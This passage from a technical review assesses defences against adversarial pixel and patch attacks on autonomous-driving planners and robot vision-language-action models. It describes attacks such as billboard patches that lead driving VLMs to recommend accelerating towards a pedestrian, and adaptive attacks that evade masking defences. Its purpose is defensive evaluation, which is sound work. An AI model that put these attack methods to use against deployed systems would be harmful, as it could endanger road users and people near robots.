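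Later figures are even lower, but they come from attackers with different powers. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports an accuracy of 16.8% when the evaluation controls the purifier's randomness. A real attacker would not normally know the random numbers, so this mainly shows that much of DiffPure's protection comes from being unpredictable. A car should therefore never run a purifier with a fixed random seed, which Bouzidi and colleagues used for DiffusionDrive to make its output repeatable.

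*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% for two standard diffusion purifiers under the DiffBreak attack, which makes smooth, broad changes that stay close to natural image statistics and limits them by visual similarity rather than by a strict cap on each pixel. A diffusion model is unlikely to remove a change that already looks natural. The same weakness probably explains why purification did so little against MIRAGE, the attack on a driving map model. Wang and colleagues did not tune MIRAGE to a particular filter, but designed it to produce images with nothing abnormal for a filter to detect.

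Purification can still do much better than JPEG. On the web-shopping pages, Lin and colleagues tested a fast purifier that needs only four runs of its network. The agent chose correctly on 87.5% of pages when the attacker was unaware of the purifier and on 57.5% when the attacker was informed, compared with 8.3% for JPEG. With a noisier version of the purifier, accuracy against the informed attacker was 80.8%, but accuracy on clean pages fell by about 5 points instead of 3. Lin and colleagues rightly treat the results against informed attackers as upper limits, because their attack used 60 steps with two random draws each, far fewer than the attack that lowered DiffPure's figure.

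They also found that purifiers can badly damage fine detail. Shrinking each photo to the 256 by 256 pixels that the diffusion model expects lowered scores on the text questions by 35.7 points, while purifying the photo at full size in overlapping tiles lowered them by 4.0. A driving planner must detect small, distant objects in a wide picture, so it would presumably need the tiles too.

### Compression that invents detail

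Räber and colleagues found that some learned compressors resist informed attackers better than JPEG does. These compressors throw away fine detail and then invent plausible replacements, such as new leaf textures on a tree. They call this quality realism, and tested its effect with CRDR, a compressor whose realism they could turn up or down. This table gives the accuracy of a classifier behind each compressor, under an attack that follows the true gradient for 400 steps:

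| Compressor | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 71.0% | 0.3% | 0.02% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.1% | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| CRDR, high realism | 62.0% | 19.2% | 6.5% |

Realism clearly helps, and Räber and colleagues give good evidence that gradient masking does not explain the difference. But 6.5% is little protection at the budget DERAIL uses. Most of their comparisons used only 10 attack steps, and high-realism CRDR kept 24.4% accuracy at 8/255 under that attack. Accuracy fell to 10.9% at 50 steps and 7.5% at 200, so the 10-step attack made the defence look almost four times as good as the longest one did.

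Invented detail is also undesirable in a driving system because a made-up lane marking could do harm, though a made-up leaf texture would not.

### Is purification fast enough for a car?

DiffusionDrive takes about 22 milliseconds per decision, and most diffusion purifiers would slow it down greatly. The purifier in *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) is one of the fastest, and it takes 1.08 seconds to process a 256 by 256 pixel image on an H100, a powerful data-centre chip. DiffusionDrive's input image is four times as large. Earlier purifiers took between 4 and 47 seconds on the same chip. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 16 metres in 1.08 seconds. The protection is also partial. With *NADD*'s purifier, a classifier correctly identified a record 44.2% of images attacked at 4/255, half of DERAIL's budget.

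The purifier that Lin and colleagues tested took 1.05 seconds per web page, also on H100 chips. DiffusionDrive's image would need about a third as many tiles, so one pass might take 0.35 seconds. But Lin and colleagues' accuracy figures combine four passes with different random noise, which would take about 1.4 seconds unless the car had enough hardware to run them in parallel.

CRDR is the only one of these purifiers that is close to fast enough to use. It averaged 15 milliseconds per image over 100 images on a consumer graphics card. If those images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels, purifying DiffusionDrive's larger image would take around 80 milliseconds, and the planner would drop from 45 decisions a second to about 10. That might be tolerable, but CRDR gave little protection against a long attack.

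Combining CRDR with a more robust network did not help either. Räber and colleagues put it in front of eleven classifiers that already ranked highly for resisting attacks, and all eleven became less accurate.

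## Does training on attacked images make driving models safer?

Adversarial training changes the planner's weights and aims to reduce how much an attack pattern of a given size shifts the planner's scores. Filters leave the planner unchanged, so any part of a pattern that gets through them can still do harm. Adversarial training also adds no delay while the car is driving, because the retrained network is the same size as before and the images need no extra processing.

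### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights that keep the network's errors small on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep them small on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(y_i,\ f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i)\big)$$

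Here $x_i$ is one of $N$ training images, $y_i$ is the right answer for it, $\delta_i$ is the attacker's pattern, $f_\theta$ is the network with weights $\theta$, and $L$ measures how wrong the output is. The inner part (max) is an attack, and the outer part (min) is ordinary training. For a planner, one round goes like this:

1. The software takes a batch of training scenes, such as one with a van ahead, where the human driver braked.
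2. It holds the weights fixed and uses a few steps of gradient ascent to find a pattern for each image that makes the planner's output as wrong as possible.
3. It runs the planner on the attacked images and compares the output with the original right answer, which is still to brake.
4. It adjusts the weights to reduce the error and moves on to the next batch.

When the van scene comes up again, the old pattern may no longer work, so the software computes a new one against the current weights. Each gradient step takes about as long as an ordinary training step, so a five-step attack makes training about six times slower. If the attack used in training finds only weak patterns, the planner won't learn to resist stronger ones.

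Bouzidi and colleagues did not test adversarial training against DERAIL. Other researchers have used attacked inputs to train two older planners, some networks that predict how other cars will move, and the perception part of a driver-assistance system. None of these studies trained a generative planner on attacked images.

A university laboratory would have enough computing power to try adversarial training for a few passes through the data, starting from a planner that already drives well. DERAIL's 20-step attack takes one to two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card, so attacking each of NAVSIM's 103,000 training scenes once would take roughly 30 to 60 hours on one such card.

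### Training on dangerous traffic is a different defence

Training on attacks has made DiffusionDrive crash less, but the attacks were dangerous manoeuvres by other cars, not changes to pixels. In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) searched for traffic situations in which a given planner crashes, then trained the planner on them. Their attacker controls the steering and acceleration of another car, which might cut in or brake sharply.

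Computing gradients through a video renderer would have been far too slow, so Seyam and colleagues copied the planner's planning head, which turns features into a path, and connected the copy to a small network that supplies the true positions of cars and lanes. They used gradients through this copy to steer the other car into the planner's path. A geometric solver then searched each scene for an escape path to use as the correct answer, and they discarded the 15% of attacks that left no escape. They rendered 50 scenes per planner as realistic video.

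In a simulator where the car keeps reacting to what it sees, this training cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate from 37.5% to 19.2%. For SparseDrive, another planner that scores several candidate trajectories, the rate fell from 28.0% to 12.2%. Performance in ordinary driving hardly changed. These are large gains from only 50 scenes. The collision rates are much higher than on a normal road because the simulator contains only staged near-crashes.

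Seyam and colleagues did not test a pixel attack, and there is little reason to expect their training to protect against one. They kept the perception part of each planner frozen, because DiffusionDrive had detected the other car in 95.9% of its collisions and still failed to avoid it. A pixel attack corrupts the features that this frozen part produces, so learning to swerve round a van helps little if the attack removes the van from those features. The training might have made attacks harder by widening the margin between braking and carrying on in dangerous scenes, but they did not measure this margin.

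Their training worked much better when the attacks targeted the planner's own weaknesses, and this finding probably does carry over to pixel attacks. Adversarial training computes fresh patterns for the same reason. DiffusionDrive's collision rate fell only to 30.8% when they trained it on scenes computed against SparseDrive, and only to 34.3% when they used scripted dangerous scenes.

### MA2T on two older planners

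The most direct evidence on adversarial training for planners comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024). *Module-wise Adaptive Adversarial Training for End-to-end Autonomous Driving* describes their method, MA2T, as the first of its kind for end-to-end driving models. They applied it to two models, UniAD and VAD. UniAD is a chain of modules that track other road users, map the road, predict motion, predict which space will be occupied, and plan a path. VAD does similar work with a more compact description of the scene. Neither is a generative driving planner that picks the highest-scoring trajectory from a set of candidates.

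Standard adversarial training attacks only the image. MA2T also adds noise to the signals that pass between modules, so for UniAD the noise enters at five points. The attack chooses all five noises to increase the sum of the modules' losses, because a pattern that harms one module's task may not harm the final path. MA2T also gives more weight to the losses of modules that are improving slowly. These weights barely moved from their starting value of 1. Zhang and colleagues report values from 0.981 to 1.023.

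The researchers started from planners that could already drive. UniAD needed three passes through the training data, each taking a full day on eight data-centre graphics cards. They then measured path error, the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds. The table shows the results for two of the six attacks, PGD and AutoAttack. PGD is repeated gradient ascent within a budget, which DERAIL also uses, and AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks. The third column gives the range for four versions of standard adversarial training.

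| Planner and attack | Ordinary training | Standard adversarial training | MA2T |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD, no attack | 1.08 m | 1.38–1.46 m | 1.28 m |
| UniAD, PGD | 2.43 m | 1.99–2.28 m | 1.72 m |
| UniAD, AutoAttack | 2.55 m | 2.15–2.68 m | 1.78 m |
| VAD, no attack | 0.73 m | 1.14–1.28 m | 1.08 m |
| VAD, PGD | 0.93 m | 1.20–1.33 m | 0.89 m |
| VAD, AutoAttack | 1.35 m | 1.42–1.48 m | 1.24 m |

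MA2T clearly helped UniAD. Under AutoAttack it reduced the error by 0.77 metres, at a cost of 0.20 metres on clean images. If those were the only two conditions, the average error would fall once more than about a fifth of images were under attack. Standard adversarial training did worse. One version even left UniAD slightly more vulnerable to AutoAttack than it had been before. (Zhang and colleagues write that MA2T consistently beats the other methods, but against a simple one-step attack all four standard versions had lower errors on UniAD.)

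Adversarial training seems to do VAD more harm than good. The four standard versions increased its error in 23 of the 24 combinations of training method and attack. MA2T reduced the error under attack by at most 0.11 metres but raised it by 0.35 metres on clean images. Ordinary VAD planned closer to the human's path under the PGD attack than MA2T-trained VAD did with no attack. On these figures, MA2T would lower VAD's average error only if more than three quarters of images were attacked.

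### How strong were the attacks?

These results probably overstate how well MA2T protects models, because its gradient attacks ran for only five steps. In DERAIL, a five-step attack on GTRS-Aug raised the share of scenes with collisions from 11% to 32%, while a 50-step attack raised it to 61%. The shorter attack therefore produced only about two fifths of the increase that the longer one did.

The VAD results are more clearly suspect because the model's path error was smaller under attack than on clean images. MA2T-trained VAD had an error of 1.08 metres on clean images, 0.89 metres under PGD, and 0.73 and 0.72 metres with patterns made to attack the ordinarily trained VAD and UniAD. An attack that aims at path error and works properly should never reduce it, since the attacker can always leave the image alone. The attacks may have increased the combined loss of all the modules, which can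 rise because detection or mapping gets worse while the path stays the same or improves. The clean figure may instead be a misprint, since a value near 0.7 would fit the other results better. Either way, the figures are poor evidence that VAD withstood a serious attack.

Three of the four standard versions of UniAD also have lower errors under the one-step attack than on clean images, by 0.02 to 0.10 metres. The one-step results on which they beat MA2T may therefore reflect the attack more than the training.

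Path error is also a poor proxy for collisions. A car 2 metres wide in a lane 3.5 metres wide has about 0.75 metres to spare on each side, so an average error of 1.78 metres could put it in the next lane. The same error could also mean that the car is in the correct lane but slightly behind where the human would have been, which is usually harmless. DERAIL's attacker deliberately causes the harmful kind of error, so a defence could halve the average error and still leave enough for such an attacker to cause a crash.

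The budgets are not comparable with DERAIL's either, because Zhang and colleagues do not give the scale of theirs. They allowed changes of up to 0.2, while DERAIL allowed up to 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues must have used a different scale, because they also tried training with changes of up to 3.2, which exceeds that whole range.

### Three adaptive attacks and a simulator

Zhang and colleagues also designed three adaptive attacks. All of them add noise inside the network as well as to the image, again for five steps. The first repeats the attack that MA2T uses in training. The second chooses each noise to increase the loss of the nearest task, so noise entering the mapping module, for instance, is meant to degrade the map. The third chooses all of the noise to increase the planning loss.

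The third attack did the most damage to the undefended planners. MA2T reduced UniAD's error under that attack by 3.49 metres, or 58%, which implies a fall from about 6.0 metres to 2.5. For VAD, the largest reported reduction was 0.54 metres, against the first attack. MA2T helped least against the second attack.

This reduction is real, but the test is unusual. Its attacker can add noise to the connections between modules, which gives it far more power than DERAIL's attacker, who can alter only the camera feed. The attacks are otherwise weak, because they run for few steps and the first is the same attack used in training. A harder test would change only the images, run each attack until more steps made no difference, and aim for a collision. Even in this test, UniAD's error under attack was still about twice its error on clean images.

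In a driving simulator, Zhang and colleagues added one precomputed pattern to every image and recorded a driving score out of 100. The pattern cut VAD's score from 37.7 to 25.6. The score for MA2T-trained VAD under attack is 35.4 in the paper's table, which would be a nearly complete recovery, but 26.9 in its text, which would be almost none.

The pattern lowered UniAD's score by only 1.5 points, which left little for the training to recover, so UniAD's results can't settle the question. MA2T-trained UniAD also braked successfully in 27.41% of emergencies while under attack, almost twice ordinary UniAD's 14.5% without an attack. Resistance to the pattern can't explain why the attacked model did better than the unattacked one. The paper also gives 27.41% for UniAD's handling of traffic signs, so one of the two numbers may be a copying error.

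A smaller experiment in the same paper repeated the training with one module's weights frozen at a time. Freezing the tracking module, near the input, had little effect on the result, while freezing the planning module made it much worse. For a generative planner, hardening the image encoder alone might therefore not be enough, and the scoring head may need to be trained on attacked examples too.

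### Randomness weakens the attack used in training

Generative models pose an extra problem for adversarial training because many of them make random draws. In *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied this problem in networks that forecast how other road users will move. Their main example, AgentFormer, turns a randomly drawn code into a possible future path, so different draws give different paths. They call their method RobustTraj.

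The attack in step 2 of adversarial training uses the gradient to find which way to change the input. If the output depends on a random draw, the gradient does too, so the attack finds weak patterns and the model learns to resist only those. Averaging the gradient over many draws, as an attacker does against a random filter, quickly slows training because adversarial training repeats the attack for every example.

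RobustTraj removes the randomness from the attack by using the average code in place of a random one:

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| g_\theta(X+\delta,\ \hat Z) - Y \big\|^2, \qquad \hat Z = \mu_\theta(X+\delta)$$

Here $X$ is the recorded motion of the road users, $Y$ is where they actually went, $g_\theta$ is the network's prediction, and $\mu_\theta$ is the centre of the distribution from which the network normally draws its code. Every step on this path from input to output is differentiable. The model still samples randomly when it trains on the attacked examples and when it is in use.

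Cao and colleagues found a second problem: adversarial training can make a generative model ignore its input. They tested a network that draws the rest of a handwritten digit when given the top-left quarter. After training on attacked quarters, it drew the same digit whichever quarter it was given. A planner that failed this way could not be misled by image attacks, but it would be useless because its paths, though reasonable-looking, would have nothing to do with the road ahead.

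To prevent this, RobustTraj trains on clean data alongside the attacked data and adds a penalty for any difference between the features of the two:

$$L(X+\delta^*,Y) + L(X,Y) + \beta\,\big\|h(X+\delta^*) - h(X)\big\|$$

where $h$ is the network's encoder and $\beta$ is 0.1. The last term directly penalises the feature change $\|\Delta Z\|$ that appears in the margin condition. The final ingredient is a set of extra training trajectories, generated with a simple model of how a car moves.

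Cao and colleagues added these parts one by one to a small version of AgentFormer. The attacker could shift recorded positions by up to 1 metre. The table gives the average distance between the true path and the best of five predictions.

| Training | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 m | 11.53 m |
| Standard adversarial training | 2.78 m | 9.20 m |
| Attack without random draws | 2.55 m | 4.35 m |
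| ... and feature penalty | 2.31 m | 4.28 m |
| ... and clean data | 2.19 m | 3.83 m |
| ... and extra trajectories | 2.11 m | 3.82 m |

Most of the protection comes from removing the random draws from the attack. Adversarial training worsens predictions on clean data, and the other parts mainly correct for this.

On the full AgentFormer, with shifts of up to half a metre, RobustTraj reduced the error under attack from 5.09 to 2.73 metres and raised the clean error only from 1.86 to 1.91 metres. With shifts of up to 1 metre, it reduced the error under attack from 8.57 to 2.86 metres. Smoothing the recorded positions, the equivalent of an image filter, reduced that error only to 7.44 metres and did more harm on clean data than RobustTraj did. These tests are more convincing than MA2T's because the attack ran for 20 steps, and Cao and colleagues found that it had stopped getting stronger by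 then.

They also connected AgentFormer to a simple planner and found ten cases in which the attack caused a collision. After the model was retrained with RobustTraj, the car avoided all ten collisions. This is encouraging, but they chose these cases because the ordinary model crashed in them, so we can't tell from this test whether the retrained model would crash in other cases.

The attacks in this study change recorded vehicle positions, not pixels. Another driver could carry one out by following a slightly odd path. A short series of positions also gives an attacker far fewer values to change than the 4.3 million in a front-camera image, so the gain may not be as large for a model that takes images as input.

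The problem of random draws applies to DiffusionDrive, which adds random noise to its anchors. The obvious way to train it adversarially would be to use images attacked to increase its ordinary training loss, with random noise at random strengths. That is essentially the DP-Attacker method, which did much less damage to DiffusionDrive than DERAIL did. A planner trained only on this weaker attack could remain vulnerable to DERAIL. Following RobustTraj, an engineer could instead fix the noise and attack the finished path, which is practical because DiffusionDrive has only two denoising steps. For planners that only score a fixed list of candidates, the difficulty is the final choice of the highest score, which DERAIL already handles by using a weighted average of the candidates.

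### Ready-made attacked images prove little

Training on attacked images takes less computation if a set of them is computed once and reused. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) included this method in a comparison of several defences. One of the two models tested was the network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead in OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system on sale to the public. The attacks altered only the part of the image that showed that vehicle.

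The next table gives the average error in estimated distance under Auto-PGD, the strongest attack in the study. A positive error means the network overestimated the distance to the vehicle, which could keep the car from braking in time.

| Defence | Vehicle within 20 m | Vehicle at 60–80 m |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5 m | 8.5 m |
| Median blur | 25.6 m | 2.2 m |
| Random resizing, padding or noise | 5.0 m | −21.3 m |
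| Regenerating the image by diffusion | 5.0 m | −3.8 m |
| Training on one-step attacks | 16.8 m | 4.0 m |
| Training on random noise | 7.4 m | 7.0 m |
| Training on a mixture | 5.8 m | 1.5 m |

Training on a mixture of four kinds of altered image looks like the best overall choice. It reduces the error at close range by more than four fifths and adds no processing time while driving, whereas regenerating each image takes one to two seconds. Chen and colleagues recommend this training for these reasons.

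But the row for random noise suggests that almost any retraining could make the old attack patterns less effective, because a pattern tuned to one set of weights often fails on another. The noise images contained no attack, yet for vehicles within 20 metres the network retrained on them had less than half the error of the network trained on real one-step attacks, though its error was larger at every longer distance. Chen and colleagues tested the retrained networks on ready-made attacked images and do not describe computing a new attack against any of them. The study therefore shows that retraining can protect against existing patterns, which is of little help against a white-box attacker, who would use the new weights to compute new ones.

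On distant vehicles with random noise in the image, the mixture-trained network also had an average error of −43 metres. It would have placed a vehicle 70 metres away at about 27 metres, and a car relying on it might have braked for no reason. Chen and colleagues explain this as a trade-off for robustness at close range, but under all three real attacks the same network was more accurate at long range than the original network. The figure may come from a fault in that one test. Positive and negative errors also cancel when averaged, so the small averages elsewhere may hide some large mistakes.

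Training their second model, a stop-sign detector, on one kind of attack made it more vulnerable to another. Its detection score under a one-step pixel attack fell from 73 out of 100 to 41 after it was trained on images of signs with sticker-like attacks. Training on the mixture raised the score to 89, again on ready-made images.

### Does ordinary augmentation help?

Developers routinely make random changes to training images, a practice called augmentation, so that a network copes better with unfamiliar conditions. If augmentation also protected planners against attacks, it would do so with much less computation than adversarial training. The best available evidence comes from GTRS-Aug, a model that Bouzidi and colleagues describe as trained with augmentation and also taught to imitate a second network.

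Augmentation did not visibly protect the planner from pixel attacks. DERAIL lowered the planner's score far more than it lowered the score of GTRS-Dense, which has the same kinds of scoring heads.

Across all the driving logs, patches lowered GTRS-Aug's score by 7.4%, more than twice the drop for either of the other GTRS planners, and raised its collision rate from 2.6% to 9.1%. Bouzidi and colleagues see some benefit against patches because in one log GTRS-Aug's score fell by 10%, less than any other planner's. But that log probably contained only 12 scenes, since its collision rates are all multiples of one twelfth. The patch caused one extra crash there for GTRS-Aug and two or three for each of the others.

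The comparison can't isolate the effect of augmentation, because the GTRS planners also differ in other ways. A proper test would train the same planner with and without augmentation. Still, the result is unsurprising, because random changes very rarely push millions of pixels in the particular directions that a gradient gives, so training on them barely prepares a planner for a white-box attack. Augmentation might help more against an attacker who lacks the planner's weights. In the small transfer test, attack patterns computed on other models lowered GTRS-Aug's score about half as much as they lowered the scores of GTRS-DP and GTRS-Dense.

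## Do the standard defences work against patches?

The defences so far have mostly been tested against faint changes to every pixel. A patch covers only a small area (one of 100 by 100 pixels fills 0.7% of the front camera's image), but within it the attacker can turn a black bumper white.

A patch has to work from many distances and angles, so it tends to use bold shapes rather than fine speckle, and a light blur does little to them. Adversarial training on faint noise may not help either, because it doesn't include changes this large. Filters can still stop some patches. JPEG compression stopped the DRIFT sticker on a robot arm, though the attack regained part of its strength once the attacker accounted for the compression.

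### Simulated stickers on the vehicle ahead

Bouzidi and colleagues optimised one pattern for each driving log and pasted it over a quarter of the nearest vehicle's outline. As a control, they pasted random colours in the same place. The last two columns use their criterion, which counts any fall in the PDM score as a successful attack.

| Planner | Collisions, no patch | Collisions, random patch | Collisions, optimised patch | "Success", random patch | "Success", optimised patch |
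|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 1.3% | 2.2% | 13.6% | 45% | 69% |
| GTRS-DP | 9.3% | 9.2% | 10.7% | 55% | 61% |
| GTRS-Aug | 2.6% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 48% | 51% |
| GTRS-Dense | 0.7% | 0.7% | 2.9% | 42% | 52% |

DiffusionDrive crashed about ten times as often with the optimised patch in view, and its average score fell from 0.91 to 0.79. A random patch that hid just as much of the vehicle hardly changed the collision rates, so the optimised pattern caused the extra crashes. The patches mostly made the car hit other traffic. DiffusionDrive left the road slightly less often with a patch than without one.

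As with the pixel attacks, the success rates are close to useless. On GTRS-Aug, the rates for the random and optimised patches differ by three points, although the optimised patch more than tripled collisions. In a separate test on a single log, a random patch was counted as 100% successful on GTRS-Aug because it lowered the score by 0.01%.

Patches added far fewer collisions than pixel attacks did. They raised the collision rate by 12 percentage points for DiffusionDrive and about 1 for GTRS-DP, compared with 37 and 39 for pixel attacks. The two experiments used different scenes, though, because the patch experiment kept only those with a suitable vehicle close ahead. Without an attack, GTRS-Dense crashed in 7.9% of scenes in the pixel experiment and 0.7% in the patch experiment.

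These figures could be too high or too low for a real sticker. Bouzidi and colleagues tested each patch on the same scenes they had used to optimise it, which makes the attack look stronger than it would on new scenes. But they made only 10 to 20 passes through each log, by default with one update to the pattern per pass, so an attacker who ran more updates could probably find a more harmful pattern. They did not print any patch and drive past it. They tried their three image filters only against pixel attacks, so the table describes undefended planners.

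### Does the effect last as the car approaches?

NAVSIM can't show whether a sticker keeps misleading a planner for several seconds. Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence on this in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*. They used a driving simulator to attack Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD, three driving models that describe the scene in words and recommend an action.

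In one scenario, the car approaches a crossing at 30 kilometres per hour while a pedestrian walks across. The patch fills a one-square-metre advertising panel on a bus shelter, and the attacker wants the model to output that the road is clear and the car should accelerate. In the other, the attacker uses a roadside billboard to try to make the model turn right on a motorway, into a concrete barrier.

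This attacker has no access to the model's weights. The attack starts from a random pattern, tries many slightly different versions, and measures how close the model's answer to each one is in meaning to the attacker's target sentence. It then shifts the pattern towards the versions that came closest. Making one patch takes about 6,000 queries.

With a patch, the models recommended the unsafe action in 73.5 to 76.0% of frames, compared with 3.8 to 6.3% without one. Fernandez and colleagues sampled a frame every half second, and the longest run of unsafe recommendations averaged 6.2 to 7.8 frames, or more than three seconds. They conclude that requiring three to five frames to agree before the car acts would not stop the attack. This follows from the run lengths, but they tested no defence.

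Dolphins mentioned the pedestrian in 92% of frames without the patch and in 21% with it. Under attack, LeapVAD still mentioned the pedestrian in 48% of frames but recommended the unsafe action in 68%, so in some frames it must have mentioned the pedestrian and still advised the car to accelerate.

Fernandez and colleagues call these experiments closed-loop, but they report the models' recommendations rather than collisions, and it is unclear whether those recommendations steered the car. They also report no control with a random pattern on the panel. Unlike generative driving planners, their models write text and do not score trajectories. The attack's persistence is still a bad sign for any planner that relies on replanning to recover.

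### Training an image encoder on patches

The closest test of adversarial training against patches comes from robotics. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) attacked OpenVLA, which controls a robot arm from a camera image and a written instruction. Their attack, EDPA, requires access only to the encoders' weights. It optimises a patch covering 5% of the image to change the image features as much as possible and disrupt their match with the instruction.

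Their defence retrains the image encoder and leaves the rest of the model alone. Write $E_0$ for the original encoder, $E$ for the new one, $v$ for a clean image and $v \oplus \delta$ for the same image with a patch. Training minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|E(v)-E_0(v)\|^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\|E(v\oplus\delta)-E_0(v)\|^2$$

The first term keeps the features of clean images unchanged so that the rest of the model can still use them. The second pulls the features of a patched image towards those of the clean one, much like the feature penalty in RobustTraj. Each training round changes the patch by one attack step, and the patch restarts from random colours every 1,000 rounds so that the encoder doesn't just learn one pattern.

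This table gives the share of tasks the robot failed, averaged over four groups of simulated tasks. UPA and UADA are two older attacks that use all of the model's weights and target its movements. The defence's training did not include them.

| Patch in view | Original encoder | Retrained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.3% | 26.8% |
| Random colours | 46.7% | 27.2% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% |
| UPA | 97.4% | 61.4% |
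| UADA | 97.4% | 78.3% |

Retraining barely reduced performance on clean images and removed about half of the failures that EDPA had added. It also removed nearly all of the harm from random patches, so the encoder became robust to an unfamiliar rectangle in the picture. The robot still failed most of its tasks under every optimised patch. Under EDPA, the failure rate ranged from 39% in the easiest task group to 91% in the long tasks, about half of which the robot fails even without a patch.

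Xu and colleagues do not say whether they computed new EDPA patches against the retrained encoder. If they reused the old ones, part of the defence's 34-point gain could come simply from the change in weights. In another experiment, they used patches computed on OpenVLA's base version against the versions trained further for these tasks, and the failure rate was 75% instead of 100%. This 25-point drop indicates how large that part might be, because the further training had no defensive purpose. The results therefore don't show how well the encoder would hold up against newly computed patches.

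Even a reused EDPA patch may be stronger than the patches the encoder trained on, because Xu and colleagues allowed up to 50,000 steps for an attack, while the restarts limited each training patch to 1,000 steps.

An engineer could apply the same method to a planner's encoder, but when a training patch hides an object, the second term still rewards the encoder for producing that object's features. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this could harm the encoder. It would be right to guess that a van continues behind a sticker on its back, but it has no way to guess correctly when a patch hides empty road in one training image and a cyclist in the next.

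### Finding the patch and removing it

A patch covers only one part of the image, so a defence can try to remove it and leave the rest untouched. Several methods train a second network to mark the patch's pixels, then paint over them. Local gradient smoothing needs no extra network. It measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels and smooths the areas with the sharpest changes, on the assumption that brightness changes more sharply in patches than in ordinary scenery.

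*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared nine patch defences on networks that detect people, using 94 kinds of patch. Without a defence, the average detection score under attack was 31 out of 100. The best three methods raised it to about 76, and local gradient smoothing raised it to 72. The methods that did well on digital images generally also worked on photographs of printed patches.

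Attackers can avoid much of this protection by making the patch look natural. Against one natural-looking pattern, the detection score was 73.5 with or without the masking method SAC. But such patches also do less harm when there is no defence, since an ordinary patch cut the undefended score to 34.

Defences that work well against ordinary patches also help much less against camouflage-like patterns when the target is a vehicle detector. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*, tested a detector in a driving simulator with patches covering a quarter of the vehicle's front-view outline, the same share as in the DERAIL test. An ordinary patch cut the detection score from 81 to 28. Local gradient smoothing restored it to 75, and PatchZero, a masking method trained on attack patches, restored it to 76. Against a camouflage-like pattern, the score was 39 with no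 defence, 51 with smoothing and only 41 with PatchZero.

### When the attacker knows about the mask

Yang and colleagues also ran an adaptive test, though on a different task, in which a classifier had to name scanned 3D objects with a patch over 20% of their outline. The table's first column gives the success rate of an attack on the classifier from many viewpoints, and the second gives the rate for an attack on the classifier and the defence together.

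| Defence | Attack on the classifier | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 100% |
| JPEG compression | 95% | 100% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 65% | 93% |
| PAD (masking) | 29% | 90% |
| PatchZero (masking) | 8% | 81% |
| SAC (masking) | 10% | 57% |
| Adversarial training on patches | 7% | 60% |
| DIFFender (diffusion model) | 61% | 45% |

Masking and adversarial training do very well in the first column and poorly in the second. PatchZero, for example, went from stopping more than nine in ten attacks to about one in five. Methods that use a separate network to find the patch do worse because the attacker can fool that network too, by looking for a pattern that misleads the classifier and also escapes the mask.

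The 45% in the last row is probably too low. The attack was less successful when it was designed with knowledge of DIFFender, which is one of the warning signs of a masked gradient. PAD shows how this can mislead a careful evaluation. Zheng and colleagues found that PAD stayed largely robust to their adaptive attack, and explained that its large segmentation model makes gradients hard to optimise. Yang and colleagues' attack, which approximates the gradient, succeeded against PAD nine times in ten. The two attacks were tested on different tasks, but a masked gradient would produce this kind of difference.

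Yang and colleagues' own defence, which moves the camera to view the object from other sides, did best. The adaptive attack succeeded against it 29% of the time. A driving planner mostly can't use this defence, because a car following a van can't circle it to see its other sides.

One recent defence for OpenVLA held up better in its designers' own tests. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) describes a check that the camera's view of the robot matches the position measured by the robot's own sensors. When the attacker had to preserve the robot's visual features, the patch did little more harm than random noise. The check has no obvious equivalent in driving, because a car's wheel sensors don't show where the van ahead should appear in the image.

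### Masks with a guarantee

Certified masking avoids the need to find the patch. It covers the image with a mask in many positions, chosen so that at least one position hides any patch up to a given size. Lu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *CertVLA*, adapt this idea to robot arms, and each decision works like this:

1. The software applies mask $i$ and runs the model, which gives an action $A_i$.
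2. It keeps mask $i$ in place, adds every other mask $j$ in turn, and gets the actions $A_{i,j}$.
3. If $A_i$ stays close to all of them, the robot carries it out with a certificate. Otherwise, the software tries the next first mask.

"Close" means that

$$\max_j \frac{d(A_{i,j},\,A_i)}{Q_{i,j}+\epsilon} \le \tau$$

where $d$ is the distance between two actions, $Q_{i,j}$ is how much that pair of masks normally changes the action on clean images, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\tau$ is a threshold set on clean runs. One of the second masks must hide the patch completely, whatever its pattern. A certified action is therefore always close to one that the model would have chosen with the patch gone. An attacker who knows everything about the method can't change that.

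The guarantee holds only if each camera image contains no more than one patch and that patch fits inside a square of known size. A patch can exceed that size as the car approaches, because its width in the image doubles when the distance falls from 10 metres to 5.

Certified masking would also be very slow on a driving planner. If the sticker is up to 200 pixels wide and the masks are 300 pixels wide, about 100 mask positions would be needed to cover the front camera's image. At DiffusionDrive's speed, testing one first mask with every second mask would take 2.2 seconds, and testing every pair would take nearly four minutes. Larger masks need fewer positions but hide more of the road.

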